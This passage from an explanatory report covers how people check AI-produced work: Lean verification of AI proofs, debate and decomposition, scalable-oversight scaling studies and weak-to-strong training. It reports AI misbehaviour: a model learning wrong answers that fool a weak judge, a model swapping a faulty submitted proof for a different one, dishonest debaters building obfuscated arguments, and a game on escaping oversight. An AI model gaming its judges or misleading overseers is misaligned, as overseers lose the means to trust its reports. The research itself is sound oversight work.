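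The missing assumptions were nearly all trivial. For example, one theorem gives a positive quantity an upper limit that is a product including log ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero and so is the limit, so the theorem holds only if ℓ is at least 2. A specialist would assume this without thinking, but the Lean statement has to include it.

Browning and colleagues fixed all the mistakes before release and have learned of no others since. By early October, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements in Lean. Those 40 therefore cannot be false, but some could still be weaker than the theorems in the papers. The sample also favours easy cases. It covers a quarter of the papers the journal published in the period, and the team rated 36 of the 50 statements at the lowest of five levels of difficulty.

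On 2 October, FormalConjectures, a public collection of formal statements of open problems, contained 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, or about one fix for every seven statements. This ratio isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and nobody knows how many mistakes remain. FrontierMath Erdős takes 50 of its 68 statements from this collection.

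AI systems make more of these mistakes when they work alone. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its formal statements compiled, but only 57% to 62% had the right meaning, depending on which of two models it used. The system still did clearly better than the others tested. Both models were Chinese, with freely downloadable weights, and the strongest models may do better.

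### Reading the statement

In August 2026, two months before its larger release, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its own model wrote the formalisations. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes. A person who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs therefore has to read only the statements, which are about 1/380 the size of the proofs.

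But the statement files also contain 218 new definitions to support 38 theorem statements. Kallel and El Louadi point out that many readers have vetted Mathlib's definitions, while a reader has to compare each new one with its standard meaning. One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra determines the group it came from. Its statement is 223 lines long, with 22 new definitions. Someone could read it in an afternoon, but only if they were a specialist in von Neumann algebras who was also fluent in Lean. OpenAI's records list the whole collection as "agent-reviewed".

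Within a day of publication, someone claimed that the groups in the counterexample fail a condition that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they note that the formal statement includes the condition with its standard definition. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it, and the critic could be right only if another definition is wrong or the kernel wrongly accepted the proof. A specialist could therefore start by checking the definitions rather than the construction.

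Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can completely take over the job of checking that a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical check needs a formal version of the question, which must then be checked too. The process ends only when a person judges that some formal text means what it should. This is a good reason not to let a program certify a statement, but programs can still help find mistakes. Models found all 11 mistakes in the *Annals* set after people had missed them. The audit prompt suggested testing definitions on special cases, much as replacing 2 with 7 exposes the faulty twin prime statement.

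### When the written proof is different

A Lean proof may also come with a written paper, and readers may assume that Lean has checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this can be wrong. Their first example is the claim that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's approval of that proof is no evidence for the argument they had submitted.

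This is to be expected if a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the theorem, so a model that starts from a faulty argument can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. The Lean version covers a liquid in three dimensions with an external force acting on it, so it doesn't settle what happens without a force.

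The dispute is about the written proof, not about this formal statement. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest result in Lean needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the functions involved are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who uses the paper's *m* + 4 bound in other work would be relying on a result that Lean hasn't checked.

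Translating mathematical text faithfully is also provably harder, in general, than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translation fails in practice.

An unfaithful translation can also cause false alarms. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating them into Lean. Of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and another four as incomplete, a false alarm rate of 27%. A system that also has to translate can therefore be much less reliable than its kernel.

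### The Riemann hypothesis

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids the second problem because it came without a written proof. Alpöge explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib answered all four in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

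1. *Is the formal statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that depends only on Mathlib. Both found an exact match.
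4. *Could it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several checkers besides Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

The raw file takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One of the independent checkers, nanoda, went through it in less than 28 minutes, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026). Another, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Claude both helped find the proof being checked and wrote con-leche. The verdict doesn't depend on con-leche, though, because nanoda and Lean's own kernel reached the same one.

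Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that they had found with the help of AI models. It took a day to settle whether the 17-million-line Lean proof was valid, while months of expert reading had not settled whether Masullo's draft was.

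Understanding the proof will take much longer. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a more readable one of 300,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of several models. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the draft has reached 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it takes from the Lean proof without proving them.

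### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979, DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people have read, criticised, simplified and used it. They thought nobody would do this with a long mechanical proof, so such proofs could not earn the same trust. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release and raise three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

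*Specification* is the problem of choosing the right definitions. One example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0. Euler had no way to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to settle on a suitable definition. A proof checker would have accepted a formal proof based on an unsuitable one.

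DeMillo and Lipton predict that for interesting theorems, this work on definitions will never establish that the definitions are free of errors. The Riemann hypothesis is good evidence against that, at least for old problems whose terms mathematicians settled long ago. The prediction is more plausible for new subjects, or for a release with 218 new definitions.

*Regress* is the problem of who checks the checker. The kernel is itself a program, and other programs translate it into a form a computer can run. DeMillo and Lipton report that in the summer of 2026, AI tools found several bugs that made Lean accept false proofs. One was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and nanoda also missed the error because it shared a blind spot with Lean. They warn that a single false theorem in a shared library could make every statement provable,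 since anything follows from a contradiction.

The nanoda failure shows a real weakness, which is that separately written checkers can have correlated errors. But such bugs are easier to deal with than human oversights. 新智元 mentions a bug in Lean's official kernel that Lean's developers fixed within four hours. After a fix, anyone can rerun old proofs through the new kernel, whereas referees can't reread fifty years of papers each time they discover a bad habit in their reviewing. Checkers that have themselves been proved correct also reduce what people have to trust, but don't eliminate it.

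*Utility* is the objection that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not. DeMillo and Lipton see almost no value in a proof that no student can read and learn a method from. They propose that AI companies choose one result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend the definitions, and answer questions. This would test understanding much as a comprehension audit does.

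Knowing only that a result is true can be very useful. Many papers prove that something holds if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a Lean proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them. People could then use those results unconditionally, even if, as DeMillo and Lipton object, nobody in practice goes through the literature removing such conditions.

Earlier replies to the 1979 argument also apply to the new one. Kallel and El Louadi agree that unread proofs don't earn belief, but reject the conclusion that mechanical checking is futile. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) points to Xavier Leroy's formally verified compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had expected program verification to fail and to leave people's confidence unchanged. Leroy's project succeeded, and made people more confident in the compiler and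 in the software they built with it.

### Between prose and Lean

Much current mathematics cannot yet be formalised in Lean. Browning and colleagues rated 74 of the 207 *Annals* papers in the two highest difficulty levels and formalised none of them. In several fields, including symplectic geometry, they found it essentially impossible even to state the theorems with Mathlib's present definitions.

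Pseudo-formalisation is an attempt to keep some of Lean's advantages in such cases. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model rewrites a proof as a series of short blocks in ordinary language. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other blocks it relies on. Blocks can't rely on each other in a circle. A model then checks the blocks one at a time, treating the conclusions each one relies on as given. Another model decides which of the reported errors are serious enough to count.

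This helps most when a proof quietly changes an earlier result. In one solution to an olympiad problem, a lemma shows that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later block uses the lemma as if it showed that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The checker rejected the block because it had been given the lemma's exact wording.

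In tests with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, pseudo-formalisation found about 90% of the errors in competition-level proofs. Asking the model to find the faulty steps directly found about as many but raised more false objections. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, pseudo-formalisation found significantly more of the errors than asking directly did. The method probably helps more with longer proofs because models tend to do worse with long texts, and its blocks stay short however long the proof is.

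Pseudo-formalisation has no kernel. A model judges every block instead, so the method can miss errors that the model doesn't understand. Rewriting the proof can also change the argument, as translating it into Lean can. To reduce this risk, a model compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences it finds. The method is a better critic, but people should rely on it only as far as its measured catch rate on similar work justifies.

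### Outside mathematics

We can also prove that a program meets a specification, a formal account of what the program should do, but someone has to write the specification first. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. We can rule that program out by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A compiler also has a fairly clear specification, because the translated program has to behave as the original does. For most software, nobody has an equally clear account of what users want.

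*Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) repeats a warning that verifying a chip means comparing two mathematical models, one of the chip and one of what its designers intended. The proof doesn't show that the physical chip behaves like the first model, or that the second includes everything the designers wanted. A chip can pass verification and still overheat if neither model includes temperature.

Kallel and El Louadi extend the point to cryptography. One of OpenAI's August results concerns the difficulty of a lattice problem related to encryption that is meant to resist quantum computers. Its Lean statement has 40 definitions of its own, including one of the class NP. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that specialists review those definitions before anyone relies on the result. They expect mechanical checks to help even less with financial models and legal compliance, because only part of what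 makes such work correct can be formalized.

A mechanical check can still reduce the work in such tasks. If an AI-written safety report includes a statistical formula, a proof assistant can confirm the derivation, leaving a reviewer more time to check whether the data support the formula's assumptions. Before a proof assistant could check the conclusion that a model is safe to release, someone would have to define harm and describe the situations in which people will use the model. The proof could pass even if the definition or description left out something dangerous.

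## Splitting the work into parts that people can judge

People may still be able to judge the parts of a piece of work when nobody can judge the whole and no program can check it. Decomposition breaks a claim into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge each one. In debate, two models argue about the work, and a person only has to judge the point they disagree on.

### Decomposition

Suppose an AI-written report concludes that moving a warehouse will save a company $400,000 a year. No single manager can judge that figure, so they split it into three (with invented numbers):

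| Part | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Rent | Saves $500,000 |
| Wages | Saves $100,000 |
| Deliveries | Cost $200,000 more |

They then split the delivery figure into 40,000 deliveries, 10 extra miles to each customer, and 50 cents a mile. The dispatcher can confirm the number of deliveries, a map gives the distance, and an accountant knows the cost per mile. All three numbers are right, but the delivery figure is wrong because the vans also have to drive back. Deliveries will cost $400,000 more, so the move will save only $200,000.

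Somebody therefore also has to check each join, which is the judgement that a claim is true if its parts are. If people keep splitting a claim in two until they have 1,024 small claims, they also have 1,023 joins to check. At five minutes per check, the small claims and joins together take about 170 hours. Splitting a claim reduces the skill needed to check it, but doesn't necessarily save time.

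Models could do most of this work. Beth Barnes, who researches such methods, described one approach, iterated amplification, on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task and gives the parts to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two of them working together. Each repetition produces a model that can handle tasks with more levels. But small error rates still add up. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each of the 2,047 judgements right, and the errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of getting them all right.

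### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using two competing models to find the parts worth checking:

1. Both models receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
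4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

A critic also points out flaws in another model's work, but in a debate that model can respond. After training, a model can answer without holding a debate.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can save work. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose a model claims that there are 26, because it counts 91 as a prime. It has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 26. Its opponent picks the half with the wrong number, and the model then splits that half:

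| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 (91 = 7 × 13) |

The judge checks each split by adding two numbers, and then tests whether 91 is prime. About 30 splits would be enough for a count of the primes up to a billion. If the original count had been right, the opponent would have had no wrong number to pick.

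Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as a question for experiments. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. One problem, as in the warehouse example, was that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack and could not find a false one. They therefore let debaters also dispute which answer the claims supported.

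### What the theorems prove

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to compare what a judge with limited computing power can settle with different kinds of help:

| Help | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can solve quickly (P) |
| One model supplies an answer and evidence | Those with answers that are quick to check (NP) |
| Two models debate, with more turns for longer questions | Those a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) |

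PSPACE includes finding the best move in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Neither a person nor a practical computer could examine every possible game, but a novice can watch two perfect players finish one game and count the score. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits.

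The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last small step wrong. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Assuming unlimited computing power is troubling, because exposing a lie could take far more computing than telling it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this assumption for the honest debater. In its simplest protocol, a model writes out every step of its work, its opponent points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is.

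Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for questions on which people disagree. Suppose a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If its opponent disputes the estimate, people rate that study, and the model wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings needed depends on how much small errors affect the conclusion. An error in one answer always changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, but it barely changes the average of a large survey, so the theorem is useful for conclusions like the average.

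In return, a model has to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be too long to write out even when the model's reasoning is short. For example, if the argument's length grew with the square of the reasoning's length, a million steps of reasoning would require a trillion steps of argument. The debaters could avoid writing it all out by expanding only the disputed parts, as in the prime count, but then the honest debater has to know which part is wrong.

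### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often can't find the error in a flawed argument. In what they call an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion rests on many plausible steps. Only a few of the steps are wrong, and neither debater can say which, though the honest one may be sure that the conclusion is false.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

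The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because those steps will usually be right whether or not the argument is sound. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is exceptionally hard, so failing to find the error means little. But they could not find a similar distinguishing feature in the physics questions they used, which included problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for each question.

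The debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defend it in the same way with another related claim. If their answer is wrong, their argument soon rests on several false claims, and they don't know which ones are false. Of ten such claims, each with an even chance of being true, about five would be false.

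The judge can't reject every long argument either, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

An expert who knows that an argument's conclusion is false may have no better idea than anyone else where the argument goes wrong. Experts often reach a conclusion through experience and concepts that laypeople lack, so an argument that a layperson could follow may have a completely different structure from the expert's own reasoning.

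Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 200 steps are wrong, checking 20 steps at random will find an error in a failed argument about 99% of the time, but proofs are rarely this robust.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater doesn't have to locate the error. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Earlier rounds test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent,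 and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim. The prover wins if it bet in the right direction and loses if it didn't, by an amount proportional to the estimator's error.

Suppose the prover splits a false conclusion into ten claims, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still classify the conclusion as false, since one of the ten must be wrong. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for a claim, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time. Betting either way gains it nothing on average, so hiding the error no longer helps it.

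But a dishonest estimator could use the same numbers against a true conclusion. If all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, giving each a 90% chance of being true makes the conclusion look false. Each estimate is off by only 10 points, so the honest prover has only a small error to expose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of changing between true and false, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. A small ρ means a robust argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the argument concludes that a majority do. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority. The probability of that many reversals is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps,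 ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make it certain that the proof contains an error.

Stability determines how many debates training needs. If a claim rests on three smaller claims, all true, and any two would be enough, then ρ is 1.5. For an argument with ten such levels, training would in theory need something like 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 debates to get a useful signal, compared with 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 if the opponent picks claims to challenge at random. If every claim needed all three of the claims below it, ρ would be 3 and this advantage would disappear.

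The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover does well against any estimator if it has a stable argument and knows whether each smaller claim is true. A correct argument may therefore fail if it is unstable. Second, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing than the prover. This part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't gain by using an unstable argument.

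The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof requires the right answers, so nobody can use it to build one. Training would have to find the estimator in some other way. The limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, not each verdict, and assumes that the human judgement at the end is right.

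No one knows how many real arguments are stable, either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate other claims, which often rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their own theorem shows why a mechanical check is attractive for proofs, since the first version contained an error in the definition of stability that three of them later found and fixed.

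### Experiments up to 2024

Researchers need tasks where the judge knows too little to be sure of the answer but somebody else knows it. The standard example is Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, discussed earlier, in which non-experts answered hard questions with help from an unreliable model. That model had no opponent to point out its mistakes.

In the first test of debate by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program, not a person. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

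Later studies mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with debaters who could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

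Two features of these studies may make debate look better than it is in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence the judge couldn't see, not from better checking. Some studies also made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a model that argues for its own answer.

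### The capability gap

Oversight should get harder as the model becomes more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this with four games between a model acting as overseer and another trying to defeat it. They rated each model's general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

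They then estimated what would happen if people used a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, used that one to oversee the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages, these were the estimates for a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other players in finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
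| Backdoor code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, and the estimate for debate approaches 50%.

The results on one set of questions were more hopeful, because judges with more general ability did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But in the code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. The figures in the table come from straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to results from single-stage games between now-outdated models. They didn't test a real chain of overseers, in which a mistake at one stage could affect the next.

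Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that other things matter besides the size of the gap in ability between the judge and the stronger model. They gave weaker models, acting as judges, the full problem and a stronger model's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, compared with consultancy. In one of these pairings, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%.

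Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges. On these tasks, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a debate and used less computing.

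### The newest results with people

Debate helped people more than AI judges in the largest recent test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

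People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but a single verdict was still weak evidence, because guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

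Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used rhetorical devices such as jargon to shift human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

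The weakest judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with cooperation, while stronger judges did about 3% or 4% worse.

### Training with debate

Debate was meant to produce better models, so its effect during training matters more than whether it helps a judge assess finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

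The judge remained reliable for much longer when the model also learned to criticise its own solutions and the judge read both sides. Accuracy during training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers directly. Debate closed 45% of the gap between those two. It also prevented most of the later decline, which is more useful in practice because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

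An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the model rebut the criticism made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished answers.

The method worked only when the critic was limited to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit prevents this, but it also stops the critic from explaining errors that take more than 150 words to describe. Obfuscated arguments may well contain such errors, and short mathematics problems with known answers are a poor test of how the method handles them.

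### Experts who can only rule answers out

Work can also be too broad for any one person to judge, even when specialists can judge its parts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides such work by field of expertise. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say that it isn't heart disease. If each possible answer falls within one specialist's field, people can estimate a model's accuracy mostly from specialists ruling answers out.

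For each question, someone picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the answer is in their field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. With *K* options, the estimate from the "no" answers is

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option − (*K* − 2).

Suppose each question has four options, a specialist has excluded one wrong option, and the model avoids that option on 90% of questions. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the excluded option, so a model that answers 30% of questions wrong should choose the excluded option on 10% of all questions.

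Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right answer, so people need to make more judgements to reach the same precision. They need about 3.9 times as many at 70% accuracy with four options, and 71 times as many at 20% accuracy with 16 options.

In one test on medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the result from the full answer key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, a typical estimate was uncertain by about 16 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also used these kinds of estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the designs they chose did better than standard ones.

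No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from known answers, so all of them were correct. But if 5% of exclusions wrongly ruled out the correct answer in the example with four options, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61%.

The method measures how often a model is right but doesn't show which of its answers to trust. It also needs a fixed list of options with a competent specialist for each. People can often list the possible diagnoses for a patient or the components that might have caused a software fault, but they can't do this for an open-ended research plan, where the best answer may be one that nobody thought to list.

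## Trusting unchecked work because checked work was right

When nobody can judge a piece of work, or any useful part of it, the main evidence left is the record of the system that produced it. The reasoning from that record goes as follows:

1. The system is accurate on tasks that people can check.
2. The unchecked tasks resemble the checked ones in the ways that affect accuracy.
3. The system behaves the same way on both.
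4. So its unchecked work is about as accurate as its checked work.

Further checking strengthens only the first premise. Suppose a system gets 2% of checkable tasks wrong, and its users are 90% sure of each of the other two premises, independently. There is then an 81% chance that both hold. If the error rate would be 30% when either fails, the expected error rate on the unchecked tasks is

0.81 × 2% + 0.19 × 30% ≈ 7.3%.

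Halving the measured error rate to 1% would lower this only to 6.5%, while becoming 95% sure of each of the other premises would lower it to 4.7%.

Even the first premise is less secure than a low error rate suggests, because the errors that checkers usually miss never enter the record.

### Why nobody checked the work

The second premise is easiest to defend when cost was the only obstacle to checking. A company that can afford expert review of 300 tasks out of 10,000 can choose them at random, so that they differ from the other 9,700 only by chance. But a sample of checked tasks can't include any that nobody is able to judge. The system may also do worse on those tasks, because developers can't reliably grade its work on them during training.

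Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how a model can do well on one task without being able to do a similar one. Developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They can't easily grade that, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts them well may have learned what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may have learned only what results those tests tend to give.

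They suggest two kinds of task for measuring how well accuracy carries over. One is work that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in the experiments on debate. The other is research completed after the model's training data ends, since the results are known but the model hasn't seen them. Both could show how quickly accuracy falls as tasks become harder to judge, but applying those findings to tasks that no expert can judge would still be extrapolation.

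### Training on weak or easy examples

Researchers have also studied whether training on flawed or easy examples can produce good work on harder ones. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had small language models label examples, with some mistakes, and trained larger models on those labels. The larger models often did better than the small ones, rather than simply copying their mistakes. The usual explanation is that a large model already has much of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. This is called weak-to-strong training, and the hope is that people could one day take the place of the small models and train AI more capable than themselves.

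The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is what the student would score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Even a student that recovers the whole gap still gets 20% of the questions wrong.

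The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with two openly available models and found consistent gains on 21 sets of language tasks. Its attempts to improve the method mostly failed. In a related 2024 study, Hase and colleagues trained models only on easy questions. These models often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

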